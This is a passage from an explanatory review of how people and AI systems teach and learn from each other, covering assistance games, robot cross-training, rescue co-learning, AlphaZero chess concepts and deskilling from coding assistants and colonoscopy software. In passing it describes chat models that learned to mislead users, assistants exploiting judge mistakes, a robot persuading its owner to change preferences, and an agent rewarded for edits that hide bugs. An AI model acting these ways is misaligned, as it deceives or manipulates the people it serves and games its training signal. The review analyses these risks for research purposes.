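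Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chat assistants in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another model or a set of hidden tests would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and to fix bugs that the user had missed. It would also gain less from misleading users, which the chat models trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings learned to do. But it could still learn to exploit mistakes by the judge, which would be a kind of reward model. AutoInteract, which appeared the year after this proposal, trains coding models in a similar way.

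### Too hard to compute

The oldest objection to assistance games is that nobody can solve them at a useful size. The robot has to plan for every belief it might hold about the goal, and for how each action by either player would change that belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the problem is exponentially easier than a general team game with private information, because only θ is private, but it is still very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a faster method and tested it on a cooking task with three ingredients and a varying number of recipes. Pairs who planned together did better than a robot that only observed, but the paper describes the method as far from handling the real world.

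AssistanceZero makes the problem manageable by giving up exact solutions and holding the simulated person's policy fixed. The assistant therefore learns to respond to a person who never learns to teach this particular assistant. This leaves out the person's side of the original game, in which someone might make one paperclip and one staple because they know how the robot will interpret it.

Two papers from July 2026 take opposite approaches to the difficulty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games that a computer can solve exactly, because one well-chosen action reveals the goal. Their block-building task belongs to this class, but many everyday jobs probably don't. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly. It gives efficient algorithms that let the two learn to earn, in the long run, at least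 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are the same. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in a particular kitchen or game.

### Goals that move

The 2016 definition also assumes that θ never changes and that the person knows it. The blueprint made both assumptions true in the Minecraft study. Outside a game, someone may look at a half-built house and decide they want a bigger window. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal would have to find one house that explains everything the person did before and after the change. A designer could instead let θ change over time, so that recent actions count for more than old ones.

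This is not enough if the assistant can influence the change. For the person with θ = 0.49, the paperclip robot's best option is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it could first persuade them to care only about staples, it could make 90 staples, which would be worth 90 by their new preference but only 45.9 by their old one. A robot that values the result by the new preference therefore gains 40 by changing the person's mind, even if it is properly uncertain about what they want and never deceives them about what it has made.

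Counting only the original preference removes this incentive, but the robot would then keep making paperclips for someone who had tried both and found they preferred staples. The shared reward is defined for a given θ, so it doesn't determine which changes of mind should count. The designer has to decide, perhaps by distinguishing between what people learn from their own experience and what the robot talks them into. The two are hard to separate when the robot also determines what people experience. For example, if it makes only staples for a year, its owner may come to prefer staples without any persuasion.

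## Person and robot learning together: assembly and rescue teams

AssistanceZero practised with simulated builders whose policies stayed fixed. When a person and a robot both learn, each has to adjust to a partner who may have changed since the last attempt. They may also swap roles as teacher and learner. In *Task Instruction*, Shah, Gluck and colleagues imagine a person teaching a robot to clean an old window. The robot's gripper can't hold the cloth, so the teacher offers a sponge and demonstrates again with wider strokes, because the sponge covers more glass. Later, the robot finds a spot of paint that the sponge won't remove and tells the teacher, who shows it how to use a razor blade.

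Researchers have tried to help human-robot pairs learn together by having them swap jobs, having the robot estimate how willing its partner is to change, and giving the pair ways to explain and record what works.

### Swapping jobs at the workbench

In human teams, cross-training means learning a teammate's job, and it seems to work best when people swap places. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) tried this with a person who places screws in three positions and a robot that drills them. The task is simple, but people do it differently. Some want to place all the screws before the robot drills any, while others want the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in place.

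The robot plans with two sets of numbers. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the workbench goes from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a. Only the person's next move is uncertain, so T represents what the robot expects the person to do. R(s, a) is the reward for each of the robot's own actions. Training repeats three steps:

1. Both partners do their normal jobs, and the robot updates T by counting what the person does in each state.
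2. They swap. The robot places screws as T predicts the person would, and the person drills. The robot adds a constant r to R(s, a) for each drilling action the person takes.
3. The robot calculates a new policy from T and R.

The designer weights the first guess at T as if it came from some number of imaginary observations. Suppose there are four, two of "place the next screw" and two of "wait". If the person places the next screw three times in a row, the estimated probability of that action rises from 50% to 5/7, or 71%. If the person drills each screw immediately after the swap, the reward for doing so rises, and the robot starts to do the same once r outweighs the initial rewards.

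The experiment had 36 participants, recruited at MIT. They first described how they wanted to do the task, and the researchers gave the robot a starting policy that clearly conflicted with their preferences. One group cross-trained in a simulation. The other group always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Their robot learned by Sarsa(λ), a close relative of the Q-learning in Sophie's Kitchen. Everyone then did the task with a real industrial robot called Abbie.

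After training, participants chose what the robot should do at each stage of the job. On average, 96% of these choices matched the robot's policy in the cross-training group, compared with 75% in the reward group. Nikolaidis and Shah also measured how uncertain the robot was about the person's next move, using the entropy rate:

H = −Σ μ(s) Σ T(s, π(s), s′) log T(s, π(s), s′)

The outer sum is over states and the inner sum is over possible next states. μ(s) is how often state s comes up, and π(s) is the robot action that the person prefers there. If the robot assigns equal probability to three placements, the inner sum contributes 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, it contributes 0.57 bits. Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, uncertainty fell significantly further with cross-training.

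The table shows the results with the real robot. The times cover only the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie was drilling.

| Measure | Cross-training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Abbie performed her role exactly according to my preference" (1–5) | 4.74 | 3.12 |
| Trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time (1–5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Both partners moving at once | 5.4 s | 3.2 s |
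| Person waiting | 7.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Robot waiting | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |

People who had cross-trained waited about 29% less than those in the reward group. (The paper gives a 41% decrease, but 41% is how much longer the reward group waited.) Some people in the reward group stood back while the robot was moving. The researchers did not compare how long the whole task took, because that depended on each person's preferred method.

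Swapping jobs may not have caused these large differences. People who took over the drilling also showed the robot what to do, whereas people who gave ratings only judged what it had done. Nikolaidis and Shah acknowledge that the second step resembles learning from demonstration. No group in their experiment demonstrated the drilling without the robot also playing the person's part, so the effect of swapping jobs can't be separated from the effect of demonstration. The 96% agreement is also ambiguous, because the robot may have learned the person's preference or the person may have come to like what the robot did.

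Swapping roles also requires each partner to be able to do the other's job. Shah and colleagues describe an alternative, perturbation training, in which partners keep their own roles while the team practises with small disturbances. This suits partners with different abilities, and studies of human and human-robot teams have found that it prepares the teams well for new versions of a task.

### When the robot should lead

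Cross-training adapts the robot to the person's way of working, which may not be the best one. Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table, and the person starts to turn it clockwise when anticlockwise would work better. If the robot always follows, it will never show the person the better way, but if it always insists on it, it may lose the person's trust.

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models how a person adapts to a robot partner. The paper calls each way of doing the task a mode. The person's adaptability, α, is the probability that, when the partners follow different modes, the person will switch to the robot's mode at the next step. The model assumes that people decide from recent events, because they have little time to think while carrying a table.

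The robot can't observe α directly, but it can estimate it from what the person does when they disagree. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, the chance that the person will give way at the next step is 1/2. If the person has already refused k times in a row, the chance is

1 / (k + 2)

It falls to 1/3 after one refusal and to 1/4 after two. Suppose the better way is worth 5 points more, and each step of disagreement costs 1.5 points in lost time and trust. Insisting once more is then worth 5/2 − 1.5 = 1 point at first, about 0.17 after one refusal and −0.25 after two. The robot should therefore give in after the second refusal. (The points are invented.)

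*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, 2017) applies the model to a robot that a person steers while software adjusts the movements. The robot has to infer both what the person wants and how willing they are to change, because the person's commands don't move anything by themselves. In an experiment, teams with this robot performed better than teams whose robot always followed the person's preference, and people's trust in the robot stayed high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern in studies of collaborative manipulation, social navigation and shared autonomy. Performance improved because many people adopted the robot's strategy. Trust ratings were "comparable", which doesn't rule out a small loss of trust.

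In this model, the robot updates its estimate of the person but not its estimate of which way is better. If it hasn't detected a box on the floor, it will lead a cooperative partner into the box, and will go around it only when a stubborn partner insists. The robot also can't tell whether someone prefers one direction out of habit or because of a sore shoulder. Assistance games at least treat the person's goal as unknown to the robot, whereas in this model the designer decides in advance what counts as better.

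### How rescue partners form and record patterns

A team can learn to cooperate only if its task gives both members a reason to. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) set out three requirements for a co-learning experiment: the partners must depend on each other, have repeated chances to adapt, and have opportunities to reflect on what happened. Some dependence should be hard, as when a stretcher needs two carriers, and some soft, as when one partner could do a job alone but more slowly. The workload should stay moderate, because people who are too busy stop paying attention to their partner.

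In *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, Van Zoelen (2025) studied how cooperation develops between people and robots in three settings: with a physical robot that participants knew a person was operating (a Wizard-of-Oz set-up), with a virtual rescue robot that used reinforcement learning, and with a robot arm that learned to hand over objects. The partners usually settled into one way of working for a while, then changed it suddenly, for example after a mistake, an unexpected move by the robot or the end of a subtask. Van Zoelen calls these ways of working collaboration patterns.

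In the rescue simulation, van Zoelen and colleagues found that the robot learned similar strategies with most people, but the details depended on whether the person adapted to the robot. When someone learned to work with one of the robot's strategies, the robot could learn to keep using that strategy. A person who keeps changing their behavior may prevent this, because a strategy that works on one attempt could fail on the next.

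The handover study lists five conditions for co-learning: a shared goal, learning at the same time, dependence on each other, the ability to adapt, and behaviour that the partner can understand. Three of the six human-robot pairs met all five. This shows that co-learning is possible in a physical task but gives little indication of how often to expect it.

Many of the patterns didn't last, partly because the partners had no way to discuss them. *Identification and Formalization of Human-Machine Collaboration Patterns* describes a shared vocabulary, or ontology, for recording them. A rescue pattern might be "If a badly wounded victim is in a collapsed building, the robot drags the victim outside, then both partners carry the stretcher." The person enters the pattern through an interface, and the robot can then do its part whenever that situation arises. The entry describes what both partners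 do, unlike most rules in an AGENTS.md file.

Teams that used this "collaboration book" improved more over time than teams without it, and people rated the collaboration much more highly. But the performance advantage disappeared in more complex situations. Participants also used the book to direct the robot, which disrupted the mutual adaptation seen in teams without it. They may have liked the collaboration more because they had more control, rather than because the partners were learning from each other.

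Van Zoelen also argues that a machine doesn't need a formal model of its partner to adapt properly. The table-carrying robot relies on such a model, which treats the partner's adaptability as a hidden variable. It uses the model to decide when to stop insisting, while the rescue robot had to learn from rewards which strategies worked. None of these studies compared the two approaches on the same task.

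### Cues, explanations, orders and questions

A robot can also help a person learn by drawing attention to something they don't know. *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2022) tested planned learning activities in an earlier rescue simulation. The activities improved people's understanding of the robot but didn't make the collaboration more fluent or improve the team's performance. Participants tended to treat the robot as a tool.

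Van den Bosch and colleagues redesigned the simulation to make the partners depend on each other more. An earthquake has hit a village, and a person and a robot have to carry the victims to a command post. Each starts with knowledge that the other lacks:

- The person knows that mud slows movement and that badly wounded victims need two carriers.
- The robot knows when another earthquake is coming and that jammed doors need two partners to open them.

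All 45 participants saw the same kinds of cues from the robot. Before an earthquake, for example, it stood in a doorway. One group had only these cues to learn from. In the other group, anyone who didn't respond received a message explaining that the robot was taking shelter, then a request to walk to the nearest doorway. If that failed too, headquarters asked why the robot might be standing there. This group could also send the robot explanations and requests.

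The robot's learning followed a script. It avoided mud once someone told it to, and came to help with badly wounded victims once it had carried one with the person. The study could therefore measure learning only in people. The researchers present this as a first step towards studying both partners.

The table shows how many people in each group answered correctly or reported the behaviour. A few answers are missing. The figures come from the paper's tables, which differ slightly from some of the totals in its text.

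| What people knew or did | Cues only | Cues and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Knew how to tell that an earthquake was coming | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
| Knew where to take shelter | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 |
| Knew where the robot would take shelter | 12 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| Noticed that mud slowed the robot | 7 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
| Sent the robot a message about carrying victims | 5 of 22 | 12 of 23 |

The cues were easy to misread. Many people in the first group thought the robot in the doorway was doing nothing. Eleven treated the shaking screen as the warning, although the earthquake had already started by then. One participant saw the robot walk through mud and concluded that robots were allowed to. People kept inventing explanations for behaviour that didn't make sense to them, and a wrong explanation could seem as convincing as a right one.

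The messages had less effect on the team's results. People who received them were hit by earthquakes 8.5 times on average, compared with 11.1 for the other group. They also crossed less mud, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Every team rescued all the victims. The groups gave similar ratings for trust, fluency and the feeling of being a team, but people who received messages reported a higher mental load, 9.7 out of 20 compared with 6.6.

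Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that the extra effort might improve performance with longer training, but they did not test this. Some of the improvement in knowledge is unsurprising, since one group was told why the robot stood in doorways and the other had to work it out. In a stronger test, people would have to apply what they had learned about this robot to a situation that no message had covered.

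### An update that makes the team worse

Once people understand a machine, an update can make their understanding wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines this problem for people who take advice from an AI system. Bansal and colleagues represent the person's mental model as a function

m: x → {T, F}

People learn through experience in which situations they can trust a system to be right. Even an imperfect mental model of this kind can greatly improve a team's results. Research has found that a more accurate version of the system can make the team perform worse if it makes mistakes in situations where people have learned to trust it.

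Suppose the kitchen robot has to put away 60 mugs and 40 glasses. It handles every mug safely but breaks half the glasses, so its success rate is 80%. Its owner has learned to carry the glasses, and nothing gets broken. An update then changes the robot so that it would break 8 of the mugs but only 2 of the glasses:

| Robot | Success rate alone | Breakages if the owner carries only the glasses |
|---|---|---|
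| Before the update | 80% | 0 |
| After the update | 90% | 8 |

The owner could adapt by carrying the mugs and leaving the glasses to the robot. That would reduce breakages to 2, but the owner would carry 60 items instead of 40. An update that handled all 60 mugs and 25 of the glasses would have a success rate of only 85%, but the owner could keep the old habit and nothing would break.

Developers can measure compatibility by the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps. The old robot handled 80 items safely. If the update that reaches 90% still handles the 20 glasses that were safe before, it keeps 72 of those 80 successes, or 90%. The update that reaches 85% could keep all 80. Developers can include this measure in their tests, although it may sometimes lead them to reject a version that would serve new users better.

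Frequent updates make the problem harder. Composer's users could get four or five versions in a day, so a programmer might still be checking for an earlier version's mistakes. Similarly, if a robot changes a little after every correction without notifying its owner, the owner's mental model could gradually become outdated.

### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether 280 online participants would notice when their feedback made an agent worse. The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then chose a new policy from a set the researchers had already trained, based on which one best matched all the corrections so far.

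The researchers warned participants that an update could help or harm. One group was told only that the agent had changed, and the new version automatically replaced the old one. In that group, 65% of the updates improved the average score over 18 boards. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The comparison used either the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board on which the two versions' scores differed most.

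When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board where the agent had been corrected chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. People who saw the board where the two versions differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. An agent can improve on the corrected board and get worse elsewhere, so replaying that board can hide the damage. Yet people felt that this replay showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent.

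At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting the agent play. Among participants who had seen the most revealing boards, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. Solomon and colleagues found no such difference in the other groups, which suggests a good comparison can help people decide when to rely on an agent.

Their software used the true scoring rule to find the most revealing board, but software with access to that rule could reject harmful updates without asking anyone. A household robot usually lacks an exact description of its owner's preferences. It could instead show the owner situations in which its old and new versions behave most differently and let the owner judge, but this experiment didn't test that method. The agent in the experiment also switched between ready-made policies, so the share of harmful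 updates may differ for an agent that learns directly from corrections.

### Testing both partners

A team's results can improve while one partner still misunderstands the other, or because the person is doing more of the work. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), part of a wider report on autonomous agents, proposes a broader evaluation of whether, over time, the agent retains corrections, the person gains understanding that transfers to other situations, and the partnership adapts when its goals, abilities or members change.

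Researchers could test whether a robot retains a correction by repeating the situation weeks later without reminding it. They would also need to check that it hasn't applied the correction too widely. "Not that shelf" might apply to one mug today, to all mugs, or to everything the robot puts away. Mirsky and colleagues note that feedback can concern an action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a lasting preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that an agent should treat these differently.

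Researchers need to test what the person has learned, not just ask whether they liked the robot. In the rescue study, participants drew the route they expected the robot to take at the start and end of the collaboration. Even at the end, 14 of 44 people predicted that it would walk through mud. Researchers could repeat the test a month later with an unfamiliar map. They could also check what the person can still do without the robot, since help can cause skills to fade. Mirsky and colleagues recommend measuring how much correction the robot needs, whether people rely on it when they should, and how well the team recovers from misunderstandings.

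Cross-training and the rescue messages were tested soon after training, with the same partner and much the same task. The collaboration book faced more complex situations, and there its advantage disappeared. A test with new partners could also help to show which side had learned. Suppose many pairs of owners and robots have worked together for a month, and researchers then rearrange some of them. These invented results show the average number of broken mugs:

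| | New robot | Experienced robot |
|---|---|---|
| **New owner** | 20 | 17 |
| **Experienced owner** | 8 | 4 |

An experienced owner prevents 12 breakages with a new robot, while an experienced robot prevents only 3 with a new owner, so the owner does most of the learning in this example. Together they prevent 16, one more than the sum of the two, which suggests a small benefit from knowing each other. If new owners broke 25 mugs with experienced robots, more than with new ones, the robots would probably have picked up habits that only their old partners understood, as the trained agents in Woodward and colleagues' collecting game did.

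## What people learn from machines, and what they lose

After a month with a kitchen robot, an owner may have learned a better way to stack glasses or forgotten how to stack them without help. To find out which, researchers have to test the person without the machine. They have done this with chess grandmasters, drone pilots, programmers and doctors.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may use ideas that people have never thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

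The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector v, a set of weights on those numbers. To find one, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it considered and rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers at the same depth in the two lines, they look for a vector that satisfies

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

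at every step, with as few non-zero weights as possible. The vector then measures something that is more present in the chosen line, such as the activity of White's pieces. For a plan that avoids something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because an idea that appears so late in training is likely to be complex.

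Many of these vectors were useless or described familiar ideas. To find the teachable ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

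The researchers then kept only the vectors that were easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained after both stages.

Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

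| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where it provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to e3. The weakness made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage, which goes against the usual principles of chess. A grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

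Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas. The test with student networks had controlled for a similar problem by training some networks on random positions, but the human test had no such comparison.

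### A coach that steps back

The grandmasters chose every move themselves. When a machine shares the controls, it also has to decide how much to do. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for people learning to race a simulated drone through a series of gates. It combines the learner's command with that of an expert program:

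a = λ a(expert) + (1 − λ) a(learner)

With λ = 0 the learner flies alone, and with λ = 1 the expert program has full control. If the expert would turn at 80% of the maximum rate and the learner at 20%, λ = 0.5 gives a turn at 50%. The coach sets λ separately for each of the learner's two controls.

The learner and the coach have different rewards, unlike the partners in an assistance game. The learner wants to fly well now, even with help, while the coach's goal is for the learner to fly well without help. It takes a lot of computation to keep calculating how well the learner would fly alone, so Wang and colleagues trained the coach on simulated learners and rewarded it whenever a learner's skill level rose.

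The simulated novices gave almost random commands, and the more skilled learners gave commands closer to the expert's. Novices improved most after successes, while skilled learners improved more after failures than novices did. Under these assumptions, the coach should help a novice through a gate but let a more skilled one make mistakes. The researchers varied the learning rates between simulated learners but didn't measure them in real people.

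With real people, the coach estimated skill at each gate from how quickly the pilot reached and passed it. It helped novices more, and the amount of help changed sharply around the gates, where a small error can cause a crash. After a failure, the pilot restarted one gate earlier.

Wang and colleagues divided 33 people into three groups of 11. Everyone flew two laps alone, trained for 15 laps over about 40 minutes, and then flew two more laps alone. One comparison group had a coach whose help faded on a fixed schedule. The other had a copilot that corrected the pilot only as much as needed to stay safe and finish the lap.

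| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned when to help | −27.9% | −3.52 |
| Faded on a schedule | −11.3% | −2.00 |
| Minimal corrections | −6.2% | −1.11 |

Only the first group improved significantly on both measures. But when Wang and colleagues compared the groups directly, the p-values were between 0.09 and 0.16, so the first coach's advantage over the others could be due to chance. Nobody practised without a coach, so the study can't show whether any of the three coaches was better than 40 minutes of ordinary practice.

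### Programmers learning with an assistant

Developers usually train coding assistants to get the code working, and this training doesn't reward the assistants for leaving some of the work to the user. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested how such assistants affect people who are learning something new.

They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. (In an early pilot on a different recruitment site, 35% of the people told not to use AI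 used it anyway. For the main study, the researchers used another site and checked screen recordings.)

People with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points out of 27 lower than people without it. The reported difference is 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. If the assistant had no effect, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. People with the assistant weren't significantly faster, but they all finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

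The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The typical person without the assistant ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for the typical person with it. Some errors, such as starting an operation without waiting for its result, are hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. People without the assistant made more of these errors, and the quiz tested the ideas needed to fix them.

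Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
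| Kept asking the assistant to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These scores average about 51% weighted by group size, so people without the assistant must have averaged about 66% to 68%. Asking only about concepts therefore seems to have preserved learning without increasing it. The 86% comes from just two people. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those keener to learn may have chosen the better ways. Typing the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the quiz score.

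The study covered about an hour of work with one library, which no participant needed for their job. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents that write whole programs, but they expect people to learn even less from them, because users may not have to think of a question.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had requested help did worse once it was gone, and people requested it more often when it cost them less.

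### Doctors used to a detection program

The programmers were learning a new skill, but experienced people might also lose one they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations.

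In late 2021, four centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen. They then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Before the program was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the program caused the fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about six of every hundred patients that they would have found before.

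But this was an observational study, and the patients in the two periods differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that other differences probably remain, and that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could affect how much they found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

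A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a detection program. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

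| Doctors | Before | With the program | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced doctors found more while the program was running, but their skill did not measurably improve. Their rate was nearly the same afterwards as before when the analysis allows for which doctor did each examination. The unadjusted rate seems higher afterwards, but the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase.

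Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who expects the program to mark growths may search less carefully on a day without it, but return to old habits once it is permanently removed.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, who found no decline in unaided detection.

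### The practice that help removes

Lost practice could explain most of these results. People build a skill by attempting a task, making mistakes and working out what went wrong, and help that finishes the task for them removes that practice.

Suppose that each error a programmer solves alone closes a fifth of the gap between their present skill and full mastery. After three errors, a beginner has closed 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the gap. After one, they have closed 20%. Both may hand in a working program, so their manager would see no difference. (The fifth is invented, but three and one are the typical numbers of errors in the Trio study.)

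The same mechanism could also explain the gains. The grandmasters had to attempt each puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's answer. The drone coach let better pilots make mistakes. The programmers who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own.

The explanation fits the Polish doctors less well. Zhou cites a study in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance when a detection program was running, so the Polish doctors may have been getting less practice at searching. But they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to lose such a well-practised skill. A change in attention or habit is at least as likely an explanation.

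None of the studies isolates practice as the cause. Shen and Tamkin counted people's errors but did not control them. A direct test would give everyone the same assistant but have it leave some people to fix their own errors.

It is also uncertain how common the losses are outside experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. This study is observational too, and people who were already improving slowly may have turned to AI more often.

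*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Records from AI products cover many people but show only what they do with the product. Experiments can test how people perform without the product, but only in small groups. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Does a less skilled person teach worse?

If people do lose skills, the machines they teach could get worse too. Anthropic argues in its summary of the Trio study that people will still need the skills to catch errors, guide an AI system's output and oversee its use in high-stakes work. Shen and Tamkin designed the quiz with this in mind, since someone who can't find an error in code is unlikely to notice one made by an AI system.

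Cursor's simplified reward for code suggestions shows how this could affect training. It favours an edit only if users accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose an agent suggests edits that hide bugs instead of fixing them. Programmers who understand the code might accept these edits 20% of the time, so training would discourage them. If the programmers lost that understanding and accepted the edits 60% of the time, training would encourage the agent to hide more bugs.

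Experiments support parts of this argument. In the Trio study, people who had an assistant understood a new library less well immediately afterwards than people who did not. Other studies show that poor feedback can harm an agent, as when a robot copied operators' rough corrections or a shopping assistant learned from polite thanks for a failed purchase. But participants in the Trio study did not have to review an AI system's code, and no one trained an agent on their corrections, so the claim that lost skill makes people worse teachers of AI is an inference. To test it, researchers could have people learn a skill with or without an assistant, have them correct copies of the same faulty agent, and compare the resulting agents.

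The risk is probably greatest with demonstrations and interventions, where the person has to do at least part of the task. Comparing two attempts often takes less skill, but some comparisons still need expertise. For example, the grandmaster who moved the bishop straight to e3 might well have rejected AlphaZero's detour, the better move, if asked to judge it without seeing what followed.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could reward coding agents for helping users improve, as the researchers did with their drone coach. They trained the coach with simulated learners, whose skill they could measure directly. A coding agent's developers would have to find out what real users can do without the agent, and most users have little reason to take a test without it.
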